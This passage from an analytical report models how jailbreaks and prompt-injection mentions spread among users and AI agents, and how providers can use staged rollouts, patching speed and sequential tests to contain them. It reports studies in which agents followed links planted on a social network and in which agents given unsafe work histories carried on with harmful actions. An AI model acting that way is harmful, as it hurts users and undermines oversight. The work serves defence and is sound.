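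As a second check, the researchers fitted growth curves. Mentions doubled every 11.5 to 13 hours, which agreed with their values of R if one mention took between 5 and 39 hours to prompt the next. That range is too wide to confirm much, because with a doubling time of 12 hours, the simple model gives an R of 1.3 at 5 hours and 3.3 at 39 hours.

Finally, they asked how far R would fall if agents passed on less. By their stated rule, cutting $\beta$ by some fraction cuts R by the same fraction. They reported that a 30% cut would leave dual-use capabilities at 2.01 and that even a 70% cut combined with faster recovery would leave all three categories above 1, and they concluded that the spread resists suppression. These figures do not follow from the rule. Under it, a 30% cut would lower dual-use capabilities from 3.53 to 2.47, and a 70% cut alone would bring the three categories to 1.06, 0.70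 and 0.38. A 10% cut would bring prompt injection down to 0.98. The published numbers match a different calculation, which reduces $f$ and puts it back into the shortcut, and the shortcut can never give a result below 1. The study therefore gives no good reason to think that containment would fail.

A better formula would still measure mentions rather than successful use. A post that warns other agents about prompt injection may count as much as one that explains how to do it. A large number of replies also doesn't show that something is spreading. *Comparing Sentiment Contagion in AI-Agent and Human Social Networks* (2026) reports that negative posts on Moltbook drew many more replies than others, but the replies were mostly neutral and there was little evidence that negativity spread from day to day.

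The Decoder reports that researchers at the security company Zenity posted links on Moltbook and recorded visits from over 1,000 separate agent endpoints within a week. Each visit meant an agent had read the post and followed the link. The visit count measures how many agents one source can reach directly, but R also depends on how many of them pass the link on, which the count doesn't measure. All of these results concern software agents, which may copy and repost quite differently from people.

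### How the share with access changes R

A simple illustration shows what R would mean for a staged deployment. All the numbers from here to the end of the discussion of patching are invented. Suppose that a jailbreak for a new feature would have an R of 3 if everyone had the feature. Suppose also that the provider gives access at random, and that only people with access can use the technique or pass it on. If a share $p$ of people have access, then only that share of the people an adopter tells can become adopters themselves:

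$$R_{\text{effective}} = p \times R$$

Epidemiologists use the same calculation for vaccination, where $p$ is the share of people who are still susceptible. People without access to the feature correspond to people who are immune.

| Share with access | Effective R | New adopters in the fifth round, from one at the start |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.3 | 0.002 |
| 20% | 0.6 | 0.08 |
| 33% | 1.0 | 1 |
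| 50% | 1.5 | 8 |
| 80% | 2.4 | 80 |
| 100% | 3.0 | 243 |

When 20% of people have access, each person who discovers the jailbreak leads to an average of 2.5 users, counting the discoverer, before it stops spreading. At 80%, it keeps spreading until most people who would want it have it. The fifth round is about a thousand times as large at 80% as at 20%, although only four times as many people have access.

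A technique that dies out in an early stage may therefore still spread in the next. If it dies out when 20% of people have access, the provider learns only that R is probably below 5. R would have to be below 1.25 for the technique to die out at 80% as well.

The provider can do better by measuring the effective R than by only noticing that nothing spread. If R is 0.6 at 20% access, the provider can calculate that R will reach the threshold of 1 at about 33%, and could stop the next stage at 25% while it works on a fix. It could use R to decide when to expand, opening the next stage only if the measured R, multiplied by the factor by which access will grow, is comfortably below 1.

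### How patching changes R

A provider can also lower R by shortening how long a technique works. Suppose each community that has a jailbreak passes it to an average of 0.3 new communities a day. If the jailbreak works for ten days in each community, R is 3. If a patch stops it after three days, R is 0.9 and the spread dies out. R stays below 1 as long as the jailbreak works for less than $1/0.3 \approx 3.3$ days in each community.

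The provider has more time to stop a jailbreak when access is limited. At 20% access, each community passes the jailbreak on at a rate of 0.06 a day, and the provider has almost 17 days to stop it. At 50% it has about a week, and at 80% just over four days. A security team that needs ten days to produce a fix would be fast enough at 20% access but not at 50% or 80%. The provider should therefore check how long its last few fixes took before it widens access.

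This calculation counts the three days from when each community takes up the technique. That fits a provider that keeps finding new variants and blocks each one about three days after it appears. A single patch that stops the technique everywhere at once would instead give communities that learned of it late less time to pass it on. If the technique starts in one community at full access, and no community drops it before the patch, an average of 2.5 communities would have it when a patch came on day three, and 20 when a patch came on day ten. In both cases a longer delay lets the technique reach more communities, but a single patch that holds will end the spread whenever it comes.

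Ordinary software is harder to patch than a hosted AI model. *Transient Dynamics of Epidemic Spreading and Its Mitigation on Large Networks* (2019) points out that a patch can take days, months or years to be released after a security flaw is discovered, and that installing patches on many devices is costly. Computer infections therefore tend to stay above the threshold at which they keep spreading, and defenders can often only slow them down. A provider that hosts its own model can change it for everyone at once, but it loses this advantage if it releases the weights.

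### When people without access pass a technique on

The calculation for limited access assumes that people without the feature don't help spread a technique. This is its least realistic assumption, because anyone can repost a jailbreak, even if they have never been able to try it.

Suppose again that 20% of people have access and that each adopter tells three people. On average, 0.6 of them have access and 2.4 do not. Suppose that one in four of those without access reposts the technique, and that each one who does also reaches three people. The average person without access then passes it to 0.15 people with access and 0.6 without. A table of these numbers is what epidemiologists call a next-generation matrix, which Kuniya (2021), in *Structure of epidemic models*, sets out for two groups:

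| | Passed on by a person with access | Passed on by a person without access |
|---|---|---|
| New people with access | 0.6 | 0.15 |
| New people without access | 2.4 | 0.6 |

Within each group, people pass the technique to only 0.6 others of their own kind, so neither group could keep it going alone. The two groups together can. One person with access leads to 3 people in the next round, then 3.6, then 4.3, with each round 1.2 times the size of the last. If $k_{ij}$ is the average number of people in group $i$ who get the technique from one person in group $j$, the overall R is:

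$$R = \frac{k_{11} + k_{22} + \sqrt{(k_{11} - k_{22})^2 + 4\,k_{12}\,k_{21}}}{2}$$

Here that comes to $(1.2 + \sqrt{0 + 1.44})/2 = 1.2$. Spread can continue even if neither group passes anything to its own members. Brouwer gives the example of a disease that mosquitoes pass only to people and people only to mosquitoes. The same could happen if members of a vetted cohort never shared jailbreaks with one another but all read and posted on the same outside forum.

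A provider can act more easily on its own users than on outsiders. To judge whether that would be enough, it could use what Kuniya and other epidemiologists call a type reproduction number. This counts the new users with access that one such user leads to, either directly or through any chain of outsiders:

$$T = k_{11} + \frac{k_{12}\,k_{21}}{1 - k_{22}}$$

In the example, T is $0.6 + 0.36/0.4 = 1.5$. The provider would have to reduce uptake among people with access by more than a third, perhaps with a safety classifier that detects the technique. If $k_{22}$ were 1 or more, outsiders would keep the technique circulating on their own, and no measure confined to the cohort could end it. The provider could still patch the feature so that the technique no longer worked.

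### Friends, busy accounts and saved copies

Invitations can break the assumption of random access. If users invite their friends, perhaps 70% of an early user's contacts will have the feature even though only 20% of the public does. With an R of 3 at full access, the effective R within that group is 2.1, instead of the 0.6 expected under random access. Brouwer notes a similar problem with vaccination, where an outbreak can take hold in a group with low coverage even though overall coverage seems high enough. *Optimal Patching in Clustered Malware Epidemics* (2014) describes malware that passes between friends and argues that patching should allow for different rates of spread within and between groups. A provider that wants to contain a technique should choose accounts at random. One that wants to learn early whether a technique can spread might admit a few whole groups of friends and accept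 somewhat more misuse within them.

R is also an average, and people can differ widely in how many others they pass a technique to. For example, a few busy accounts supplied a large part of the JailbreakHub collection. *Large-Scale Analysis of Persuasive Content on Moltbook* (2026) cites earlier research that found a small set of "superspreaders" often drives propaganda on social networks. As an extreme example, suppose one adopter in 20 passes a jailbreak to 60 others and the rest tell nobody. R is still 3, but about 95% of discoveries go no further. Even with the feature open to everyone, ten separate discoveries would all fail to spread about six times in ten. The provider might then conclude that the feature is safe when it had only been lucky. On the other hand, it could stop most of the spread by finding and banning a few accounts.

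People may also need to hear of a technique more than once before they try it, particularly if they risk losing their account. *Going Viral* (2018) contrasts epidemic models, in which one contact can be enough, with threshold models, in which a person may need several. If a person tries a jailbreak only after two particular friends have used it, both friends need access first. With random access, the chance that both have it is 4% when 20% of users have access and 64% when 80% do. Limited spread at an early stage would then be even weaker evidence about later stages than the simple model suggests. *Local cascades induced global contagion* (2016) adds that a steady flow of people who adopt something independently can set off rapid cascades that thresholds alone would have prevented. People who discover jailbreaks on their own can have this effect, and they keep appearing for as long as a feature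 is open.

Saved copies create a different problem because they carry a technique from one stage to the next. If 50 people separately discover the jailbreak in the earlier example, with 20% access and an R of 3, then 125 people use it before it dies out, at 2.5 users per discovery. They also tell 300 people who don't have the feature yet and who, in this version, save the text without reposting it. When access widens to 80%, three-quarters of those people get the feature. The new stage therefore begins with 225 people who already have a working jailbreak, just as the effective R rises to 2.4.

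Brouwer's model of waterborne diseases accounts for how long the pathogen survives in the water, because it can infect people long after the person who left it there has recovered. For a jailbreak, the provider should likewise consider how long the text stays available and keeps working, rather than how long its inventor stays interested. It should therefore patch every known technique before it opens the next stage, including those that seem to have fallen out of use.

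### What a provider would have to measure

To estimate how long a technique stays in use and how fast its number of users is growing, a provider would need the dates when each account first and last used it successfully. The provider would have to group reworded versions of the technique together and separate successes from failed attempts. It would also need to know who had access on each date, which is difficult if people share accounts or open several.

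Finding out who learned the technique from whom is harder, since most sharing happens on other companies' platforms. It would help if the company matched its logs to public posts, because people who copy a text often copy its typos. The company could also ask members of a vetted cohort where they heard of a method. Without such evidence, it will mistake independent discoveries of the same jailbreak for spread from one person to another, and overestimate R.

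Early estimates can also be too low. *Networks and the Epidemiology of Infectious Disease* says that detailed contact tracing can measure R directly, but warns of problems with data quality and censoring, where observation stops before all the events have happened. If adopters each tell three people over ten days at a steady rate, they will have told an average of only 0.6 people after two days. If most adopters in the logs are recent, a simple average could put R below 1 even though the technique is spreading quickly. To avoid this, the provider would have to count only adopters who have had time to pass the technique on, or correct for the time recent adopters have left.

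The provider should also calculate R in more than one way. According to *The Failure of R0*, few of the methods for deriving it from models agree with each other, and few give the true average number of new cases. If one method gives 0.7 and another 1.3, the provider doesn't know whether the technique is spreading and shouldn't widen access based on the lower figure.

No provider seems to have published an estimate of R for a jailbreak. The closest work, *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (Wu, Ying and colleagues, 2026), deals with AI agents that hand tasks to one another. For identical agents, Wu and colleagues write R as $d \times q$, where $d$ is the number of other sessions that receive work from an affected session before it is corrected, and $q$ is the chance that a recipient carries on with the harmful task. They gave agents unsafe work histories in 20 test scenarios,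 and the four main model set-ups carried out the harmful action in 40% to 95% of them. If $q$ were 40% in real use, R would exceed 1 once each affected session handed its work to more than 2.5 others. Wu and colleagues did not measure $d$, and they warn against inferring R from their test results. They say that estimating R would require experiments on whole groups of agents that record contact and recovery as they happen.

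## Predicting a full rollout from a partial one

A provider usually can't trace who passed a jailbreak to whom, so it may never get a good estimate of the reproduction number. It can still try to use what it counts at each stage to predict how much harm a full release would cause. The obvious way is to give a feature to a random half of users and compare them with the other half. Companies test most changes to their websites this way, and it works as long as each user's outcome depends only on their own access.

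Shared techniques break that condition. Suppose someone with the new feature finds a jailbreak and posts it, and people without the feature use it on the older product. Harm then rises in both groups, and comparing them misses the increase they share. Harm may also appear only once many people have access, for example if two members of a group chat must both have a feature before they can misuse it together. If a random 1% of users have the feature, both people will have it in only one pair in 10,000. The comparison can also make a feature look more dangerous than it is. If people without an image editor ask friends who have it to make abusive pictures for them, the group with the editor will look worse than it would if everyone made their own.

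Statisticians call the effect of one user's access on other users' outcomes interference. A provider deciding on a full release needs the total effect, which is the difference in average outcome between everyone having the feature and no one having it. For $n$ users, where $Y_i$ is the outcome of user $i$ (such as the number of harmful outputs they produce), this is:

$$\text{total effect} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big(Y_i(\text{everyone has access}) - Y_i(\text{no one has access})\Big)$$

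The provider can measure the "no one" half before launch but has to predict the other half. The rates below are invented, and the provider wouldn't know the last row in advance.

| Share with access | Harmful outputs per 1,000 users with access | Per 1,000 users without access | Per 1,000 users overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | – | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 25% | 1.25 | 0.75 | 0.875 |
| 50% | 1.80 | 1.20 | 1.50 |
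| 100% | 3.50 | – | 3.50 |

At 50% access, the ordinary comparison gives a difference of 0.60. The total effect is 3.00, five times as large.

### The staggered-rollout estimator

*Staggered Rollout Designs Enable Causal Inference Under Interference Without Network Knowledge* (Cortez, Eichhorn and Yu, 2022) shows how to estimate the total effect without knowing who influences whom. The method relies on widening access in stages to randomly chosen users, which many companies do anyway. The paper cites LinkedIn, which expanded an experiment from 1% to 20% of users over five days.

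The provider draws a random number between 0 and 1 for each account. At the 25% stage it opens the feature to accounts with numbers up to 0.25, and at the 50% stage to those with numbers up to 0.50. Each cohort is then a random sample, and nobody loses access as the share grows. Before launch and at every stage, the provider records the average outcome of all users, including those without the feature, because harm that reaches them counts too.

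The method assumes that each person's outcome depends on combinations of at most $k$ people's access:

$$Y_i = \sum_{|S| \le k} c_{i,S} \prod_{j \in S} z_j$$

Here $z_j$ is 1 if user $j$ has access and 0 if not, and $S$ is any group of up to $k$ people, which may include user $i$. The product is 1 only when everyone in the group has access, and $c_{i,S}$ is the amount this adds to user $i$'s outcome. For the empty group, $c_{i,S}$ is the outcome before launch. The assumption limits only how many people's access must combine to produce an effect, so a user can still have hundreds of contacts who all affect them differently. With $k = 1$, each person's access has a separate effect, while $k = 2$ also allows effects that occur only when two people both have access. For a "hangout room" that holds up to five people, Cortez and colleagues suggest $k = 5$.

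If a random share $p$ of users have access, all the members of a group of two have it with probability $p^2$, all the members of a group of three with probability $p^3$, and so on. The expected average outcome is therefore a polynomial of degree $k$:

$$F(p) = a_0 + a_1 p + a_2 p^2 + \dots + a_k p^k$$

This polynomial has $k + 1$ unknown coefficients. Each measurement at a new share gives one equation, so $k + 1$ measurements are enough, just as two points determine a line and three determine a parabola. The measurement before launch is one of them, which leaves $k$ stages to run.

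The provider doesn't need to work out the coefficients. If the shares are $x_0 = 0, x_1, \dots, x_k$ and the measured averages are $y_0, y_1, \dots, y_k$, a standard formula called Lagrange interpolation gives the value at 100% as a weighted sum:

$$\hat F(1) = \sum_{t=0}^{k} w_t\, y_t, \qquad w_t = \prod_{s \ne t} \frac{1 - x_s}{x_t - x_s}$$

Subtracting $y_0$ from this prediction gives the estimated total effect.

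### A worked example

For the overall rates in the invented table, assuming $k = 2$, the weight for the 50% stage is $\frac{(1 - 0)(1 - 0.25)}{(0.5 - 0)(0.5 - 0.25)} = 6$. The other weights follow in the same way.

| Share with access | Harmful outputs per 1,000 users | Weight | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.50 | 3 | 1.50 |
| 25% | 0.875 | −8 | −7.00 |
| 50% | 1.50 | 6 | 9.00 |
| Predicted at 100% | | | 3.50 |

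The total effect is $3.50 - 0.50 = 3.00$. Scaling up the 25% result in a straight line would have multiplied the rise of 0.375 by four, predicting a rise of only 1.50, to a level of 2.00. The fitted curve is $0.50 + p + 2p^2$, and the straight line misses most of the growth in effects that need two people, which contribute 0.125 at 25% access and 2.00 at full access.

The large weights also magnify measurement errors. If the three measurements have equal and independent errors, the error in the prediction is $\sqrt{3^2 + 8^2 + 6^2} \approx 10.4$ times as large. With a million users and independent harmful outputs, chance alone would give the prediction of 3.50 a standard error of about 0.34. With 100,000 users, the standard error would be about 1.1, too large for the provider to rule out either a mild increase or a very large one. Real errors would probably be larger, because one person with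 a jailbreak can produce hundreds of harmful outputs.

Predictions are least precise early in a rollout, when a provider most wants them. If the provider stops at 10% access and has measured only at 0%, 5% and 10%, the weights become 171, −360 and 190, and errors grow about 440 times. Cortez and colleagues show that when the stages are evenly spaced up to a share $p$, the variance (the square of the standard error) grows in proportion to $(k/p)^{2k}$. A higher $k$ therefore greatly reduces precision, and it also requires more stages.

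Choosing $k$ is hard. Cortez and colleagues recommend erring on the low side, as is usual when fitting polynomials. But when harm accelerates with access, a low $k$ will tend to predict too little harm, which is the more dangerous mistake here. Adding a stage gives the provider a way to check the prediction. In the example, the quadratic predicts 2.375 at 75% access. If the provider measured 2.60 instead, a cubic through all four points would raise the prediction for full access from 3.50 to 4.40. However, even with a million users, the gap between 2.375 and 2.60 could be due to chance.

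Cortez and colleagues tested the estimator only on synthetic data. They generated random networks in which a few people had many connections, and compared the estimator with an ordinary comparison of groups and with regressions that used information about each person's neighbours. Their estimator was right on average. The other methods stayed biased even as the population or the share with access grew, except when interference was close to zero. But they generated the outcomes from a polynomial of known degree, so the tests show how the estimator performs when its assumption holds and provide little evidence about whether it does.

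### Concentrating access in part of the population

The error comes mainly from predicting far beyond the observed shares. *Analysis of Two-Stage Rollout Designs with Clustering for Causal Inference* (Cortez-Rodriguez, Eichhorn and Yu, 2025) describes a design that reduces that distance without giving more people access. It first selects part of the population, then runs a staggered rollout within that group. A provider willing to give 10% of its users access could select 20% of all its users and open the feature to a quarter, then half, of those selected. It would fit the curve using the shares 0%, 25% and 50%, then multiply the resulting effect by five because only a fifth of users were eligible. Errors of the same size in the population's average would be multiplied by about 51 instead of about 440.

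This design biases the estimate because it cuts links between selected and unselected people. An effect that requires two people to have access never appears if only one of them is eligible. When all the effects increase harm, the estimate is too low on average. In the worked example, choosing the 20% at random would include both members of only 4% of pairs. Multiplying the measured effect by five would then capture only a fifth of the pair effects, so the estimated total effect would average 1.40 instead of 3.00.

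Choosing whole clusters of connected users reduces this bias. If 90% of the pair effects fell within clusters, the expected estimate would rise to 2.84. But tightly connected users are often alike, so a few clusters may not represent the population well. Cortez-Rodriguez and colleagues point out that using clusters with few links between them can therefore make the estimate vary more.

They tested the design on three real networks: 1,005 members of a research institution who emailed one another, 10,312 bloggers, and 14,436 DVDs that Amazon customers bought together. The outcomes were again synthetic. On the DVD network, with $k = 3$ and 10% given access, they measured the mean squared error, which is the average squared gap between estimate and truth.

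| Design | Mean squared error |
|---|---|
| Ordinary staggered rollout | 38 |
| Two stages, selected at random | 0.32 |
| Two stages, clusters based on product categories | about 0.2 |
| Two stages, clusters based on the full network | about 0.02 |

The true effect in this simulation was a little over 2, so a typical error of about 6 made the estimate useless. The typical error fell to about 0.5 with product categories and 0.15 with the full network. At $k = 1$ or $k = 2$, the two-stage design without clusters gave little or no improvement.

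An AI provider could use company accounts or shared workspaces as clusters. These would capture sharing between colleagues but not between strangers on Discord, so many of the links through which jailbreaks spread would still connect different clusters.

### Learning from changes over time

The staggered-rollout estimator uses one average per stage. Shirani and Bayati (2023), in *Causal Message Passing for Experiments with Unknown and General Network Interference*, use the path the average takes within each stage as well. If people influence one another, this week's outcomes help to determine next week's. Their method, causal message passing, learns that relationship from the data and then runs it forward for full access and for no access. In a simple version, with $\nu_t$ as the average outcome in week $t$ and $p$ as the share with access, the rule is:

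$$\nu_{t+1} = (a + bp) + (c + dp)\,\nu_t$$

In another invented example, next week's rate of harmful outputs is 0.32 plus 0.56 times this week's at 20% access, and 0.425 plus 0.65 times this week's at 50% access. If the constant and the multiplier both change linearly with access, next week's rate is 0.60 plus 0.80 times this week's at full access, and 0.25 plus 0.50 times this week's at no access. The rate would settle at $0.60/(1 - 0.80) = 3.00$ at full access and at 0.50 at no access, so the total effect is 2.50.

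This method can also give badly wrong predictions. If the provider had measured 0.71 instead of 0.65 at the 50% stage, the multiplier at full access would be 0.96 and the rate would settle at 15. At a multiplier of 1 or more, the rate would never settle. The weekly data help the provider estimate the rule, but the provider still has to extend it to a level of access it hasn't seen.

Shirani and Bayati tested causal message passing in simulations. One had ten clusters, in which each person was linked to about five people in their own cluster and about one outside it, and access rose from 20% to 50%. The true total effect was 10. The method's estimate came close to that, while the ordinary comparison found only the direct effect of 1. On a real Facebook network of 4,039 people, again with simulated outcomes, the method was slightly biased. The researchers say it remains effective with as few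 as 500 people and about 60 time periods, which would be two months for a provider that takes daily measurements.

Many products have strong daily or weekly patterns, which can look like effects of the rollout. Shirani, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Validate Counterfactual Estimations in the Presence of General Network Interference?*, added a step that estimates and removes these patterns, assuming that they and the feature's effect add together. They also choose between versions of the model by hiding blocks of time and checking which version predicts them best. Their six test environments combined real data with simulated outcomes, and included one based on New York taxi routes and a social network of thousands of AI agents whose feeds the researchers reordered. They report that the method was robust across these environments. However, a model that predicts hidden weeks well at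 20% and 50% access may not predict well at 100%.

*Validating Causal Message Passing Against Network-Aware Methods on Real Experiments* (Tan, Shirani and colleagues, 2026) is the only test here on real outcomes. It compares causal message passing with a method that uses data on which participants served the same customers. The data came from two experiments in a service business, with about 7,000 and 4,000 participants in roles like those of ride-sharing drivers. The two methods agreed on the direction of the effect for all three metrics in both experiments. On the metric used to decide whether to launch, the ordinary comparison gave the opposite direction both times. In the larger experiment, it showed an improvement that could have been chance, while both other methods found a statistically significant deterioration.

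That is encouraging, but nobody knows the true effects, and both methods could be wrong in the same way. In three of the six results, one method found a statistically significant effect and the other did not. Tan and colleagues published only directions and significance, so the sizes of the estimates, which a provider needs to forecast harm, may have differed a lot.

### How well the methods fit jailbreaks

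Long chains of sharing are a serious problem for the staggered-rollout estimator. If a jailbreak passes through five people who each need access to use it and pass it on, the last person's outcome depends on all five having access. At 25% access, only about one such chain in 1,000 is complete, and at 50% about one in 32. If chains of this length added 2.00 harmful outputs per 1,000 users at full access in the worked example, they would add only 0.002 at the first stage and 0.06 at the second. The quadratic would then predict 3.86 at full access, but the true figure would be 5.50.

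The prediction can also be too high, because further access adds little once everyone who wants a jailbreak has one. Cortez and colleagues say their assumption generally excludes this kind of saturation, as well as threshold models.

The estimator also assumes that the outcome at each stage depends only on who has access, but a jailbreak may take weeks to spread, as those in the JailbreakHub data often did. A provider that measured after one week would miss much of the harm. Waiting longer creates another problem because people save what they learn, so harm at 50% access depends partly on how long the 25% stage lasted.

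Outside events can move the baseline between measurements. If a jailbreak written for a rival's model raised the rate among all users by 0.10 just before the 50% measurement, the weight of 6 on that measurement would add 0.60 to the prediction. Cortez and colleagues suggest estimating such changes from people who remain at their baseline throughout, then subtracting them. With jailbreaks, people without access may not remain at their baseline. In the first table, their rate rises from 0.50 to 1.20 because of the feature. A provider that mistook this rise for an outside trend and subtracted it would estimate a total effect of 0.80 instead of 3.00.

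Patches distort the prediction even more, because the measurements before and after a patch describe different products. Suppose the provider halves the feature's effect on harm just before the 50% stage, so that the measured rate is 1.00 instead of 1.50. The formula then predicts 0.50 at full access, the same rate as before launch, but the patched feature would produce 2.00. A provider that fixed a problem promptly could therefore conclude that its feature does no harm. Causal message passing has a similar weakness, since a patch changes the rule that the method is meant to learn. Tan and colleagues warn that the method needs fairly stable interference.

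Leaving the product unpatched during the measurement would defeat much of the purpose of a staged deployment. The provider would do better to give separate groups different shares of access at the same time, perhaps 0%, 25% and 50% in comparable countries. Shirani and colleagues describe earlier research that varies access between clusters in this way. All the groups would then have the same version and experience many of the same outside events. However, jailbreaks spread easily across borders, so the 0% group would still be affected.

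All of these methods also require the provider to choose early users at random. A provider can't predict the public's behaviour from that of forty vetted hospitals, whatever curve it fits to the data. None of the five papers reports an AI provider using these methods to judge the safety of a rollout, so it is unclear whether any provider does.

A provider could still use the same measurements for an easier question, whether harm is growing faster than access. In the worked example, doubling access from 25% to 50% raised the added harm from 0.375 to 1.00, which is 0.25 more than proportional growth would give. With a million users and independent outputs, the standard error of that excess is about 0.07. The provider would have good reason to distrust any forecast that scales up its early results in proportion to access, even if it couldn't tell whether full access would bring 3 or 5 harmful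 outputs per 1,000 users.

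## Statistical rules for widening or halting a rollout

A provider that can't forecast the harm of a full release can still decide in advance what would make it widen or halt the rollout. Software companies have long used such rules, mainly to catch crashes. *Safe Velocity* (Xia, Bhardwaj and colleagues, 2019) describes the rules Microsoft used for its Office programs, under the name "controlled rollout".

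In an ordinary phased rollout, a company compares measurements such as crash rates before and after a release. These also vary with the day of the week and holidays, so the comparison can usually detect only changes of about 10% or more. Microsoft instead compared randomly assigned groups with and without the new version at each stage, so outside events affected both groups equally. With enough users, this method can detect differences of less than 1%.

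| Stage | Users | Length | Condition for moving on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dogfood (developers and staff volunteers) | Under 100 to several hundred | Days to a week | People use the feature, and no guardrail metric worsens by more than about 10% |
| Internal (other staff) | Hundreds to thousands | Up to a week | The same limit on guardrail metrics, and no harm to product use |
| Insiders (outside volunteers) | Tens to hundreds of thousands | 2–4 weeks | Direct measures of the feature improve, and nothing else gets worse |
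| Production (the public) | Hundreds of thousands to millions | 2–4 weeks or longer | The main measures of success improve, possibly at some cost elsewhere |

A guardrail metric is one that a release must not worsen, such as the crash rate or loading time. To decide how long a stage should last, a team first chooses the smallest change it wants to detect. If $\mu$ is the metric's average, $\sigma$ its standard deviation and $\Delta$ the proportional change, each group needs about this many users:

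$$n = \frac{16\,\sigma^2}{(\Delta\mu)^2}$$

If 5% of users have a crash, a test at the usual 5% level needs about 30,000 users in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a 10% change in the crash rate. Harmful outputs are much rarer. At the rate of 0.5 per 1,000 users in the earlier invented example, the same test would need 3.2 million users in each group to detect a 10% change and about 32,000 to detect a doubling. An early stage can therefore miss a large rise in misuse while detecting a small rise in crashes.

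The team then runs the stage until enough people have used the product. For one crash metric in Office 365, the first stage needed seven days to detect a 10% change. A second week would have added only about 20% more users and lowered the detectable change to about 8%, so Xia and colleagues considered seven days the best length.

Microsoft's system alerted data scientists and the feature's owners when a metric moved past a preset limit. They could also set it to shut down a rollout automatically if the damage was extreme.

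The early users were employees and volunteers, who can differ greatly from the public. When Microsoft tried a new default view in Word for Android, most of the volunteers who sent feedback liked it. But measured engagement rose only among people who created or edited documents, about 30% of users. It fell among those who only read them, and the team redesigned the feature. Volunteers for an AI feature are probably just as unrepresentative of the people who would misuse it.

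### Why daily checks cause false alarms

A standard test at the 5% level gives a false alarm one time in 20 if the team runs it once, at a sample size chosen in advance. A team that checks every day and stops at the first significant result raises its risk of a false alarm. With 14 independent checks, the probability of at least one would be $1 - 0.95^{14}$, or 51%. Daily checks share most of their data, so the real probability is lower, but still far above 5%.

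*Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (2026) simulated 1,000 survey experiments in which the true effect was zero. With continuous checking, an ordinary test had produced a false positive in about 35% of them by the time 2,500 people had responded. A test designed for continuous checking did so in fewer than 5%.

A false alarm leads to an unnecessary rollback. Widening the rollout too soon can do more damage. If a team eager to launch opens the next stage on the first day that the harm rate looks acceptable, that day's rate may be low only by chance.

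Sequential tests allow for repeated checks. *Some Statistical and Data Challenges When Building Early-Stage Digital Experimentation and Measurement* (2024) describes one of the earliest, the sequential probability ratio test. To apply it to harmful use, a provider would choose an acceptable rate of harmful sessions, $\lambda_0$, and an unacceptable one, $\lambda_1$. It would also set $\alpha$, the chance of halting a feature whose rate is acceptable, and $\beta$, the chance of widening access to one whose rate is not. After $n$ sessions, $k$ of them harmful, the score for rare events is:

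$$L = k \ln\frac{\lambda_1}{\lambda_0} - n(\lambda_1 - \lambda_0)$$

The score is the logarithm of how many times more likely the data are at the unacceptable rate than at the acceptable one. The provider compares it with two limits after every session:

$$\text{halt if } L \ge \ln\frac{1-\beta}{\alpha}, \qquad \text{widen if } L \le \ln\frac{\beta}{1-\alpha}, \qquad \text{otherwise wait}$$

Suppose the acceptable rate of harmful sessions is 1 in 100,000 and the unacceptable rate is 3 in 100,000, with $\alpha$ at 5% and $\beta$ at 1%. The provider halts the rollout if the score reaches 2.99 and widens access if it falls to −4.55. Each harmful session adds 1.10 to the score, and every 100,000 sessions subtract 2. Here is an invented rollout with 100,000 sessions a day.

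| Day | Harmful sessions that day | Total so far | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 3 | 5 | 1.49 |
| 3 | 4 | 9 | 3.89 |

The provider would halt during the third day. With no harmful sessions, it could have widened access after about 228,000 sessions, and each harmful session would have added about 55,000 to that number. A provider without a particular unacceptable rate to test against can use a mixture version of the test, which averages over many possible rates.

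The test assumes a constant rate, but a spreading jailbreak makes the rate rise. If the provider kept the same count running through three quiet weeks, the score would fall to −42, and it would then take about 41 harmful sessions in quick succession to trigger a halt. Starting a new count each week would avoid this, but the provider would have to divide $\alpha$ among the weeks to keep the overall chance of a false alarm the same.

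Companies already use sequential methods. *Rapid Regression Detection in Software Deployments through Sequential Testing* (2022) reports that Netflix used them to stop faulty releases automatically in canary tests, which try new software on a small scale first. *Anytime-Valid Confidence Sequences in an Enterprise A/B Testing Platform* (Maharaj, Sinha and colleagues, 2023) describes how Adobe built them into a commercial testing service.

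GrowthBook's *Safe Rollouts*, a guide to the company's release software, describes a default schedule that goes from 1% of users to 5%, 10%, 25% and 50% before full release. The software rolls a feature back if a sequential test finds that it harms a guardrail metric. If the results are still inconclusive at the end, GrowthBook advises customers to release the feature, because there is no clear evidence of harm. That is reasonable for a new checkout button, but a short stage will usually be inconclusive about rare and serious misuse, so an AI provider should wait instead.

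### A budget for acceptable loss

*Balancing Risk and Reward* (Li, Mao and Bojinov, 2023) calculates the size of each stage from the results so far, instead of fixing the percentages in advance. The company sets a budget $B$, the largest total loss it will accept during the rollout, and a tolerance $\delta$, the highest probability it will accept of exceeding that budget. The total is the feature's effect, summed over everyone who gets it. Losses are negative, so a budget of −500 allows a loss of 500 points on whatever scale the company uses.

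With $T$ stages, the company can divide the tolerance evenly by allowing each stage a chance of $1 - (1-\delta)^{1/T}$. It then gives access to the largest number of new users $m$ that satisfies:

$$Y + \mu_1 m - \mu_0 (m + M) - z\,\sigma(m) \ge B$$

Here $M$ is the number of people who had the feature in earlier stages, and $Y$ is the total of their outcomes. The company's current estimates of the average outcome with and without the feature are $\mu_1$ and $\mu_0$. The first three terms give the expected total effect after the next stage. The fourth is a safety margin, where $z$ is about 3.09 for a tolerance of 0.1% per stage and

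$$\sigma(m)^2 = m^2 v_1^2 + m s_1^2 + (m+M)^2 v_0^2 + (m+M) s_0^2$$

The $v$ terms measure how uncertain the two averages are, and the $s$ terms measure how much individual users vary. The margin shrinks as the company learns more about the averages.

In their simulations, Li and colleagues use ten stages of 500 people each, a budget of −500 and a tolerance of 1%. They also set the variance between users at 10 and start with almost no knowledge of the averages (a mean of 0 and a variance of 100 for each). With these values, the formula allows only 11 people to have the feature at the first stage. The second stage depends on how those 11 do compared with the other 489, as these two invented results show.

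| Average of the 11 with access | Average of the other 489 | Expected total effect after the next stage | Safety margin | People given access next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | −126 | 374 | 115 |
| 2 | 1 | +248 | 747 | 241 |

In the first case, the feature seems to make each user a point worse off, yet access grows from 11 people to 115. The formula determines how much exposure the company's budget allows, not whether the feature is worth releasing. A provider would need a separate rule for abandoning features that look harmful, or it could keep using its budget on them.

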